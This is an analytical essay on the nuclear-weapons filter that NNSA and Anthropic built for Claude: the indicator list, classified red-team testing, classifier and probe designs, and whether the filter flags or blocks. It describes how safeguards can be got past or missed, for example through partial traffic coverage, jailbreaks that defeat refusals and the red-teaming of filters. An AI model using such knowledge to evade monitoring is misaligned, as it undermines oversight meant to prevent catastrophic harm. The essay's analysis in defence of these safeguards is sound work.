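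Combining the elements is probably the best option. A sensitive subject, unusual detail and a troubling purpose are each weak evidence, but conversations with all three are much rarer than conversations with one. If each were 25 times as common in concerning conversations as in others, and they occurred independently, the combination would be 25 × 25 × 25, or about 15,600, times as common, which exceeds the 10,000 needed in the earlier example. Real indicators overlap, so the true figure would be lower, and a rule requiring all three would miss anyone who didn't reveal their purpose. A filter can avoid this problem by adding up the evidence without requiring every element.

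### Public or controlled release

Anyone can criticize a public list. A reactor physicist could point out that an entry covers ordinary coursework, and a small AI company could use the list without negotiating with anybody. The U.S. Department of Energy has accepted this kind of openness before, when it addressed an undated edition of its booklet to people in industry as well as government. But someone planning a weapon could also read the list and learn what the government worries about and what the filter detects. Whoever writes the list would therefore have to keep the entries broad, which would make them less precise.

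Controlled release allows more exact entries because fewer people see them. It protects the list less than classification would, since the recipients have no clearances and may work on ordinary office networks. In a 2023 briefing on controlled unclassified information, the U.S. Department of Energy warned that such material can be the easiest route for an adversary and that losing it in aggregate is among the most significant risks to national security. Each company that receives an indicator list is another place it could leak from. Controlled release also keeps outside critics from judging whether the entries are sensible.

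An agency can also publish part of an indicator list and restrict the rest. The department has long done something similar with its archive rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project on Government Secrecy* includes a redacted version of the department's guide for declassifying historical records, dated October 2005, three months after that year's edition of the booklet. The public got all of the word list and part of the guide. For a chatbot filter, NNSA could publish the subject headings and the kinds of conversation that should always be allowed, and share the technical details only with companies. Publishing the allowed kinds would take little work, since regulations already list the areas that officials presume to be unclassified. It would also give a student who was wrongly refused something to cite.

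### Who updates the list, and when

The department reprinted its main rule and its example unchanged after 13 years, which did little harm because old files don't change. But chatbots change as companies release new models several times a year, and users take up new subjects when the news changes. The government's criteria also change. For example, in its 2022 review of classification guidance, the U.S. Department of Energy revised its list of "keystones", the fundamental pieces of information that need protection under executive order.

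Updating the list, like writing it, requires knowledge that is split between NNSA and the company. NNSA is the first to know when officials declassify a fact or testers find a new weakness in a model, while the company is the first to see an entry start flagging harmless conversations. A workable procedure would need each to tell the other what it learns, with the company describing patterns instead of sharing users' conversations.

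Updates can also reveal new concerns. If the bakery adds an entry on flour storage in March, anyone with both versions of the list knows that something about flour storage began to worry the bakery around then. An agency can obscure when a concern arose by saving its changes for a scheduled revision, perhaps twice a year, but a known gap would then stay open for up to six months. A sensible compromise is to send urgent additions to a small group at once and hold the rest for the scheduled revision.

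Politics can interrupt the arrangement. In March, Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reported that President Trump had directed federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, and noted the company's filter project with NNSA. A company can keep using a list after such a break, but it may lose access to the people who could correct it. A dispute with one developer would be less likely to disrupt a permanent program that served all of them. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would direct NNSA to set up an AI nuclear evaluation program. The industry could also distribute a revised list quickly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop a shared understanding of threats, evaluations and safeguards,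 but only the government can check the list against the classified criteria.

### Export-control lists as a source of criteria

Governments already publish one set of detailed nuclear criteria for people without clearances. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, maintains two lists, one of items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use and one of dual-use items, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Many entries give measurable limits, so a manufacturer can check a machine's specifications against the list to find out whether exporting it requires a license.

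These lists are much more specific than the department's booklet. Governments accepted the disclosure because export controls depend on thousands of companies recognizing sensitive orders. An AI company can use the same entries without asking permission or risking revealing a secret. They would be most useful for conversations about buying or making equipment.

The lists fit other conversations less well, because a conversation has no measurement equivalent to a machine's specification. They concentrate on materials, equipment and related technology and contain little about weapon design, which governments keep secret. The group's technology controls also exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, although part of the worry about AI is that a model might assemble public information into something more useful. Member governments must agree on every change, so revisions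 can be slow. The limits also partly reflect what industry would accept, so an item just below a limit isn't necessarily harmless. Many of the people who ask a chatbot about a listed item will be exporters, lawyers and customs officers trying to obey the rules.

American export law also has criteria based on purpose. An exporter who knows that an unlisted item is meant for a nuclear explosive program generally needs a license to export it. The Commerce Department publishes a list of warning signs for exporters, such as a customer who won't say what a product is for, or a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business, like sophisticated equipment ordered by a small bakery. Signs like these contain no information about weapons, and a company could adapt many of them for a filter.

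Export law could also limit who may work with a more detailed list. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. If NNSA included such technology in the list, an AI company might need a license before some of its engineers could read it.

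## Testing AI models inside classified facilities

NNSA drew up its indicator list after a year of testing Claude in a secure environment. Weapons experts could not have done this testing through the public website, because their questions might reveal secrets and they can judge some of the answers only by comparing them with classified knowledge. They therefore need access to the model in a secure environment.

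A company first prepares a copy of its model and moves it into a government cloud, a group of data-center computers that officials have approved for secret work. Experts with clearances question the model there and judge its answers. Officials then decide which findings the company may read. The company learns less than it would from a test on its own servers, and each step limits what it learns in a different way.

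### Preparing and moving the model

The company has to choose which version of its model to send. In February 2026, Anthropic described its biology tests in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how it tested the model. Where refusals would have spoiled a test, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make the public model decline harmful requests. Testing that version measures what the model can do, rather than what an ordinary user can get from the public one. NNSA would need to test both versions to design safeguards, because testing only a public model that refuses every question could miss what it can do if someone gets past the refusals.

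Testing by people takes so long that Anthropic ran its biology red-teaming on an earlier version of Opus 4.6. It then used scores from automated tests to argue that the released model had similar abilities. Anthropic can't make the same argument about nuclear weapons, because it runs no nuclear tests of its own. Unless NNSA repeats some tests on the final version, nobody knows how well the results from an earlier version apply to it.

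Testing a model inside a classified facility can change the result. Anthropic gave its models search and research tools for the biology knowledge tests, but classified networks normally have no connection to the public internet. Unless the facility stores a library of public documents, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and the test may underestimate what it can do for a user at home. Giving the model classified documents would make the test overestimate this, because an outsider couldn't supply them.

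Company engineers without clearances also can't read the model's failed attempts in a classified test. In the biology work, Anthropic studied failed attempts and rewrote its prompts to fix them, so that the scores would reflect the model's real ability. Testers who know weapons well but the model poorly might get weak answers from it and conclude that it knows little. A company can get clearances for a few of its engineers, but those engineers can't tell their colleagues the details of what went wrong.

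### Asking the right questions

Experts have limited time, and rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 200 questions. An expert who asks 100 questions has about a 61% chance (0.995<sup>100</sup>) of never seeing one. As a rule of thumb, if testers ask *n* randomly chosen questions and see no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 harmless answers, the rate could still be close to 1%, and a popular chatbot will receive far more than 300 questions. Experts who know where to look find more failures than they would by asking random questions, but they may not think of everything a stranger would try.

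If NNSA stored a large set of questions with secret answers, it could automatically test each new model on the whole set with little extra work. These tests would reveal only weaknesses that their authors had foreseen, so NNSA would still need people to look for others.

Experts also differ from the people a filter is meant to stop, because they already know what to ask. A model that gives an expert a dangerous answer may not much help someone who couldn't have framed the question or recognized a mistake in the reply. Researchers therefore try to measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

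Anthropic measured uplift in biology by splitting 20 molecular biologists with doctorates into two groups, one with the model and one with only the internet. Participants had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on new biological procedures. Expert graders scored the group with the model roughly twice as high, although they did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic needed the internet-only group to tell how much the model contributed to the quality of the work.

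A nuclear version of this trial would be hard to run. Weapons specialists know too much to stand in for novices, and people without clearances can't enter the facility. If the trial took place outside, the participants' reports might contain Restricted Data. NNSA could recruit scientists who hold clearances but have never worked on weapons, though there are fewer of them and they are still better trained than most of the public. Expert red-teaming is easier to arrange, but it doesn't show how much a model would help non-experts.

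### Telling a right answer from a convincing one

Judging the answers is the step that most needs a classified facility. Language models can be wrong without sounding unsure. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that chemistry testers saw the model present quantities with the same confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them. The testers could tell the difference only by recalculating the quantities themselves. Many chemists without clearances can check a chemical calculation, but for parts of weapon design, everyone who can check the result and is allowed to discuss it holds a clearance.

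A cleared expert can tell whether an answer is correct, however alarming or dull it sounds. But because secrecy is an imperfect guide to danger, testers who counted only answers that matched secrets would record some harmless answers and miss some dangerous ones. They need to judge separately whether an answer is secret and whether it would help someone cause harm.

### What the company gets back

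According to Anthropic, NNSA protects sensitive nuclear information by sharing "only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company. Suppose testers ask 20 questions and the model gives dangerous answers to three. If NNSA reports only the score, even an engineer who had seen all 20 questions would have 1,140 possible combinations of three to consider. If NNSA adds that all three concerned timing, and five of the 20 questions did, only 10 combinations remain. This guidance makes the failures easier to find, but it also reveals that timing matters.

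Scores can mislead readers who don't know how the testers got them. Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write a laboratory procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus with help from one of its models. Graders then counted the critical failures in each procedure, where fewer failures suggest a more helpful model.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
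| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |

Opus 4.6 looks less helpful than the model before it based on the scores, but its users had a day less, and Anthropic warned that the shorter time might explain part of the result. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for concern from 4.5 failures to 1.8 after consulting experts, so even a finding that a model was on the safe side of the threshold would depend on when Anthropic reported it. If NNSA changed the length or difficulty of its tests between models and sent back only a number, Anthropic might mistake the effect of the new test for a change in Claude.

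If a company receives a poor score with little explanation, its obvious response is to block more of the subject. Doing so may well cover the weakness, but it would cause more false alarms than a precise fix.

### Results that arrive after the next model

NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and Anthropic announced its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June. Releases have not slowed since. Between February and June 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and it published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1.

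If a company releases a model every twelve weeks, and NNSA needs eight weeks to receive a model, test it and clear the findings, the findings apply to the newest model for only four weeks in every twelve. Classification can take longer than the testing. A new classification ruling may take up to 90 days, slightly longer than the interval between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so a company could release a newer model before a difficult question about the previous one is settled.

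When test results arrive late, reassuring findings lose more of their value than alarming ones. If an older model gave dangerous help on some subject, a stronger successor probably can too, unless the company has changed its training to prevent it. A finding that the older model lacked useful knowledge is much weaker evidence about what the successor can do.

### NNSA's tests since 2024

The public record starts in November 2024, when Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in a top secret environment. Outsiders can't easily check that, since agencies don't usually announce what they run on top secret systems. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's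 cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. The Opus 4.6 system card dates the start of the formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024, while Anthropic dated it to April when it announced the filter. Perhaps the two sides signed an agreement in February and began testing in April.

The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic withheld the findings because of their sensitivity, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

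By August 2025, Axios was describing the partnership as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. An agency that wants to use a model needs to know whether it leaks or invents information when trusted staff use it, whereas developers building a filter for the public need to know what the model gives to unvetted people who could misuse it. The same test sessions can serve both purposes, but the two purposes compete for the experts' time.

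In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum that told the Department of Energy to build classified and unclassified tests of AI models. It is unclear whether that instruction still binds the department. President Trump issued his own memorandum on AI and national security in June 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that it calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries. Testing companies' models for nuclear weapons knowledge would fit those aims, but the department could also pursue them without such tests. If Congress passed the July 2026 bill on an NNSA evaluation program, that program would be harder for a president to drop than an instruction in a memorandum.

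The Commerce Department has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models for national security risks before release. CAISI, working with other parts of the government, spent one week assessing whether Opus 4.6 could give biology experts accurate procedures and practical ideas. It can't simply take over the nuclear work, because the Department of Energy has authority over Restricted Data. There is also no settled process yet for all new models. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) noted that the vetting framework in a June 2026 executive order was voluntary and still incomplete.

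NNSA now has a better place to run tests. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services, and called it the first cloud with enterprise authorization to process such data. It connects the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites. Its stated uses are product development, simulation and data analysis, and it will also support NNSA's part of the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The announcement does not mention testing commercial models for weapons risks.

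The cloud could still make such tests easier. Experts at several sites could question the same copy of a model and compare its answers with weapons data stored beside it. The 2024 testers may not have been able to do this, because approval to handle top secret material doesn't automatically cover Restricted Data. Some may have had to judge answers from memory or on a separate system. But the new cloud is approved only up to the Secret level, so it would not suit tests that drew on the most sensitive weapons information.

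### Whether there is a risk to filter

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told WIRED that the work assumes nuclear capabilities that the science does not support. Anthropic replied that it builds safeguards for future risks. It was defending the filter as a precaution, which can be sensible even if the present danger is small, and did not contradict Khlaaf on what Claude could do at the time.

The two may disagree less about the present than they seem to. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic judged that current models fell short of its threshold for substantially helping a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is one of the company's few public judgments that cover nuclear weapons. The card gives pages of evidence on biology but none on nuclear weapons, so readers have to take the nuclear part on trust.

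The filter's existence also doesn't show whether NNSA's tests found a serious weakness. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% belief that they did, and that a cautious company would build a filter 90% of the time after such a finding and 60% of the time without one. On learning that Anthropic built a filter, the outsider should raise the 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. These numbers are invented, but outsiders learn little from a company building a filter if it would probably build one either way.

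Evidence from chemistry supports both sides. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 rated its help at or near the level of a specialist in several areas. That weakens any general claim that language models are too unreliable to matter in weapons work, and Mythos 5 is much newer than the models NNSA tested during the filter's design. But the same testers found that, without specialized prompting, the model struggled to produce approaches beyond the published literature on chemical threats. Khlaaf's argument about training data is strongest on this point, because governments have kept much of the detailed knowledge of nuclear weapon design out of print for 80 years, so a model may have less to learn from.

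NNSA's results could show which consideration matters more, but they are secret whether Claude answered well or badly. A weapons program could use a list of the subjects Claude answered well to find useful questions, and a list of its mistakes to discard wrong ideas. In the AI industry, the Frontier Model Forum similarly releases material from its nuclear work only after experts have reviewed it, because publishing such material may spread dangerous information.

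A one-line verdict would reveal much less than a list. Anthropic publishes such verdicts on biology, and NNSA could in principle say that a model gave no significant help to a would-be weapon maker. But if NNSA said this about several models and then said nothing about a later one, its silence would amount to another selective "no comment". Officials who foresee this have a reason to say nothing from the start.

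Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests found a real danger, found nothing, or were too limited to find out. Even so, few people doubt the harm that a nuclear weapon would do, so even a small chance that a model could help build one would justify a filter that rarely blocks honest users. That small chance would not be enough to justify refusing large numbers of them, and a company that wanted more than a light precaution should give the public better evidence.

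### After the February 2026 order

When Axios first reported the tests in 2024, it said it was uncertain whether they would continue under the next president. They did continue, and NNSA and Anthropic announced the filter seven months after President Trump took office. The break between the government and Anthropic came in February 2026, over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Salem cited a *Washington Post* account in which the argument came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

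Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which he said barred military contractors from doing business with it. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* listed two Department of Energy laboratories that used Claude, Lawrence Berkeley and Lawrence Livermore, the latter a nuclear weapons laboratory. The government's central purchasing agency also ended the agreement that had made Claude available to all three branches. According to retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan, quoted in PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, Claude was also in use on classified systems.

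An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology." Read strictly, the order would cover the nuclear tests, because testing a model means running it. A narrower reading would let NNSA test a model it no longer relied on for its own work. The narrower reading makes more sense for security, because the public could keep using Claude whatever federal agencies did, and a government that distrusts a company has more reason to test its products.

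It is not publicly clear which reading the department chose, or whether NNSA has tested any Anthropic model since. The order alone doesn't prove that the tests stopped, because agencies applied it unevenly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, were losing access to Mythos 5 nearly four months after the president had told agencies to stop. That month the Commerce Department also barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, over a cybersecurity concern, and Anthropic took both models down for everyone. When Commerce lifted the restrictions about two and a half weeks later, according to AP, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to government-approved American organizations.

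The six months ended around the start of September without a reconciliation. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that did not entirely agree about Anthropic.

Anthropic's documents give little indication of whether the testing continued. Its *Genesis Mission partnership* lists the nuclear filter among "past projects" with the Department of Energy, which suggests that the joint development had finished, but not necessarily the testing. The Opus 4.6 card in February had a short section on nuclear risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear section. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks, the two thresholds for weapons production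 concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had introduced the third edition of that policy on February 24, days before the president's order, so the change of emphasis may have nothing to do with the dispute. The company also never published its nuclear results, and it could have left out the system card section while the tests continued.

The uncertainty matters more for nuclear weapons than it would for biology. If CAISI stopped testing Claude's biology skills, Anthropic would still have its own trials and outside contractors. For nuclear weapons, the company relied on its partners, chiefly NNSA, and had no tests of its own. If NNSA did stop testing in early 2026, Anthropic has since released several more capable models without the agency examining their nuclear knowledge, and has relied on an indicator list drawn from tests of much older models.

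## Turning the list into a filter and running it

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the indicator list into a filter, ran it on synthetic prompts based on NNSA's examples, and sent the results to the agency to check. They then refined the filter using NNSA's feedback and repeated the cycle.

Engineers can test the filter on synthetic prompts. Suppose the bakery's head baker gives them one example labeled concerning, in which a rival asks about the timing of the steps between mixing and baking. The engineers have a language model write thirty versions of it, some blunt, some rambling and some in French, along with thirty harmless questions about gluten and opening hours. The baker then checks how the filter labeled all sixty. This way, the baker can evaluate the filter without reading customers' messages or telling the engineers which step matters.

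An expert needs to check each rewritten prompt because rewriting can remove whatever made the original concerning. If the language model turns the rival into a home cook planning a Sunday loaf, the new prompt is probably harmless, but it may keep the original's label. The check is also the only stage at which someone who knows the classified criteria reads what the company has written. At two minutes per prompt, checking 300 would take ten hours, so NNSA could do several rounds, but checking 30,000 would take one person half a year.

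It is unclear whether Anthropic also trained the filter on these prompts. Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, but Anthropic mentions them only when describing testing. This matters because a filter usually does better on examples it was trained on than on new ones.

### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the nuclear filter works internally. Two papers from January 2026, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, describe how large developers build similar filters. NNSA's list could work with any of the methods in these papers.

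The simplest method is to give a language model the rules and have it label each conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) did this with three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, using a fixed written instruction to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This requires no training, so a company could apply a revised list the same day. But checking every conversation with a second model as capable as the first could double the computing cost. For nuclear weapons, the instruction would also contain the indicator list, so every computer running the filter would hold a copy of a document that the government probably wants few people to see.

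Training a smaller model takes more work at the start, but the model costs less to run. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers. Staff first write a "constitution", a set of rules describing permitted and restricted content. A language model then writes conversations that illustrate the rules, and engineers train a smaller model to label those conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the developers as saying that they can adapt quickly to new threats by updating the rules. NNSA's list suits this method because it helps to describe both permitted and restricted content. Once trained, the filter can run without a copy of the list, although its weights may retain traces of it.

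*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. That version also judged questions and answers separately. An answer such as "about twice as long as that" means little without the question, so the newer filters read both together.

A probe is cheaper still, because it reuses calculations that the main model has already made. As a model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

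*z* = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, and *b* a constant. The formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns the score *z* into a probability, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance that the conversation is concerning and a score of 3 means about 95%. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

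Training a probe is harder than the formula suggests because the training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to score the text while the model is still writing. Suppose two training conversations both open with "I run a small bakery", and one of them goes on to ask for a rival's secret recipe. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% score for the harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each position in the text a training weight proportional to *e*<sup>*z*</sup>. A position where *z* is 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one where *z* is −3, so the label has little effect on the harmless opening. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, which prevents a single odd word from triggering the filter.

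On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get harmful information, their best probe let harmful answers through about 1.4% of the time, almost matching a small separate model. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than that model. That would be a serious fault in a nuclear filter, since physics students and reactor engineers would be among the people most often flagged. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. New designs helped but did not make the probes reliable on every kind of input.

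### Cheap checks first

Developers now combine these methods by having a filter that uses little compute check everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a better one. Cunningham and colleagues compared four arrangements, using rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows the compute each arrangement uses relative to the first.

| Arrangement | Computing cost | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
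|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a small model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Most of the last saving in compute comes from replacing the first check. In the third arrangement, the first model checks all traffic and takes about a third as much compute to run as the second, which checks about 10% of traffic. If checking all traffic with the second model takes 1 unit of compute, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. In the fourth arrangement, the first check takes almost no compute and the second covers 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the third arrangement's total, which matches the measured saving.

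The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the final arrangement's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but the rebuilt version of the original system in the table refused only 0.073%. The final arrangement also refused slightly more than the two before it. Anthropic measured the 0.05% in December 2025 by running the filter alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users. Per million exchanges, the probe would have sent about 55,000 to the second check, and users would have received about 500 refusals.

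In Google DeepMind's combination, the probe settles cases with very high or very low scores by itself, and a language model judges those in between. Kramár and colleagues found that this made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though with wide margins of uncertainty. In Anthropic's arrangement, a high probe score only leads to a second check, so the probe alone can't cause a refusal. Anthropic's arrangement is probably better for nuclear subjects, because its probe often flagged harmless science.

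Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage design that OpenAI has used. A fast filter checks whether a conversation concerns biology, not whether it is dangerous, and a second filter that uses more compute examines the conversations that do. The same design would suit nuclear weapons well, because recognizing that a conversation is about nuclear technology requires no classified information. Only the second filter would need NNSA's list, and few conversations would reach that stage.

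A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a company that releases models often has to train a new probe each time. Its engineers can do this without NNSA if they have kept the training examples, and they can test the new probe on prompts whose labels the agency has already confirmed. Those prompts may therefore remain useful longer than any one version of the filter.

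### Flagging or blocking

Once a filter finds a concerning conversation, the company can stop the answer or let it through and flag the conversation for review. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) said the nuclear filter can "block" conversations. Anthropic's announcement describes identifying and monitoring them, but doesn't say that the filter blocks them. The company uses both methods elsewhere. Its 2025 plan for its strongest safeguards describes filters that block in real time and more powerful ones that check conversations afterwards for attempts to get around the safeguards.

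Blocking keeps a dangerous answer from reaching the user, while flagging only lets the company respond later, perhaps by closing the account. But building a nuclear weapon takes years and a great deal of equipment, so discovering an attempt a day late would still be valuable. Flagging also lets reviewers consider a person's whole series of questions, which may reveal more than any single one.

Mistaken flags also harm users much less than mistaken refusals, although a stranger may read the flagged conversation. Anthropic still accepts mistaken refusals in some fields. It stated in its September 2026 system card that its cybersecurity filters would keep blocking some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution".

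Because the criteria are secret, there are two more reasons to flag doubtful cases rather than block them. Company staff can't look up whether a doubtful answer is dangerous, so they will often be unsure whether a block is justified. Unlike a flag, a block also shows the user immediately which question caused it, and a pattern of blocks could reveal where the sensitive points are.

### Explaining a refusal

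Someone who gets a refusal will want to know why, but nobody is in a good position to explain. The company may know which indicator the conversation matched, but it may not be free to disclose a list that NNSA shared in confidence. It also may not know why the indicator is on the list. NNSA knows why but may be unable to say, and it doesn't have free access to the conversation.

The bakery's chatbot has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it tells a customer, "I can't discuss how long our dough rests", it gives away the Confidential fact that resting matters. "I can't discuss the timing of our process" reveals less but is also less helpful to an honest customer. "I can't help with that" reveals almost nothing, but the customer won't know why the chatbot refused.

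Vague refusals can also create more false alarms. A student who doesn't know which part of a question triggered the refusal may try several rewordings, and a reviewer could mistake this for someone testing the filter.

A company can still safely name the general subject and point to the areas that federal regulations presume to be unclassified, such as medicine and basic physics. It can have its own staff reconsider a refusal, although they would be applying the list, not the classified criteria. It can also exempt people whose work it has checked. Anthropic already relaxes its biology filters for vetted life scientists, and in September 2026 it planned to do the same for cybersecurity professionals. A similar program for reactor engineers would prevent many mistaken refusals, but it would not give them security clearances, so the company would still need to withhold possible Restricted Data.

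### What happened on real traffic

By August 2025, Anthropic was using the nuclear filter to monitor an undisclosed percentage of Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

What a partial filter catches depends on how the company selects the traffic to check. Suppose the filter checks a random 5% of conversations and never makes a mistake. Someone who asked about weapons in a single conversation would be caught only 5% of the time. If the same person asked in 50 conversations, the chance of catching at least one would be about 92% (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>). Random coverage is much better at finding a long project than a single dangerous answer. But if the company covered 5% of users instead, the other 95% could return as often as they liked without being checked.

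The filter produced no false alarms in tests on synthetic prompts, but it did on real traffic. In the one example Anthropic gave, events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, and the filter wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic prompts had been clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, while real conversations were "more complex and surprising". A test also can't include events that happen after it is written.

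A later step corrected these mistakes. Anthropic uses "hierarchical summarization", which reviews several flagged conversations together. A single question about uranium enrichment may be hard to interpret, but if two hundred people ask about it in the same week and most mention the same news reports, the innocent explanation becomes obvious. A group review may also clear a concerning conversation along with the harmless ones around it, so it works best if each conversation gets some individual attention too.

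This correction was possible because the filter had flagged the conversations for later review. If it had blocked them, people trying to understand the news would have received refusals before the review could supply the context. News events are also when the most people have a legitimate reason to ask about nuclear weapons, so a filter that blocked immediately would make many of its mistakes then.

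The filter also flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who entered them during routine work and didn't know the filter was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red-teamers weren't writing prompts for this filter. But they were trying to sound concerning, which a real weapons developer might avoid, and Anthropic did not report how many of their prompts the filter missed. Anthropic concluded that the filter performed well on real traffic but published no count of flags, false alarms or confirmed cases, so outsiders can't judge how well it performed.

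### What other companies do about nuclear risks

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, hoping that other developers would build similar safeguards with NNSA. Axios listed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as fellow founders of the Forum. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

Other companies could probably copy the engineering. A company with the list could generate examples and train a small model much as Anthropic did, and a filter that reads only text could in principle check another company's chatbot. A probe depends on one model's activations, so it couldn't be reused this way. Getting the agency's time and building a review process that can sort out false alarms would be harder. NNSA staff would need to check each new partner's labels, and each partner would have different users asking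 different questions. It is unclear whether any other company has adopted the approach.

Amazon has published the most specific nuclear result among the other companies. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of nearly 800 participants by an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, that measured whether the model helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. A model crosses Amazon's threshold only if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction, beyond what public sources offer, that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.

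Nova 2.0 Lite stayed below the threshold both for nuclear weapons and overall, but it improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' plans for radiological attacks, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring of the relevant topics. A list focused on nuclear weapons development might not cover radiological attacks.

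The study also shows that a company can run a large trial that includes nuclear weapons without waiting for access to a classified facility, although Krishna and colleagues don't explain how graders judged the nuclear answers. They interpret the nuclear result as confirming that Amazon's existing safety systems work, but the model may instead have lacked the knowledge. Comparing the model with a version without safeguards would help to separate the two explanations. Of the four kinds of weapon, the report's automated tests cover only chemical and biological ones.

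Google's published work is less specific about nuclear weapons. Kramár and colleagues report that their research informed the probes now running in Gemini, but those probes look for cyberattacks. Their paper also quotes a 2025 statement by Google that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model "generates detailed technical knowledge of CBRN domains" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and gave some help at some stages of causing harm. The statement doesn't separate the four domains, so it's unclear whether any of the help concerned nuclear weapons.

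In 2025, Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards covered all four kinds of weapon. Its July 2026 policy no longer has a nuclear threshold. In that policy, Anthropic promises to keep filters at least as robust as the original Constitutional Classifiers, but only for chemical and biological weapons. The company may well still run the nuclear filter, though the promise does not require it to.

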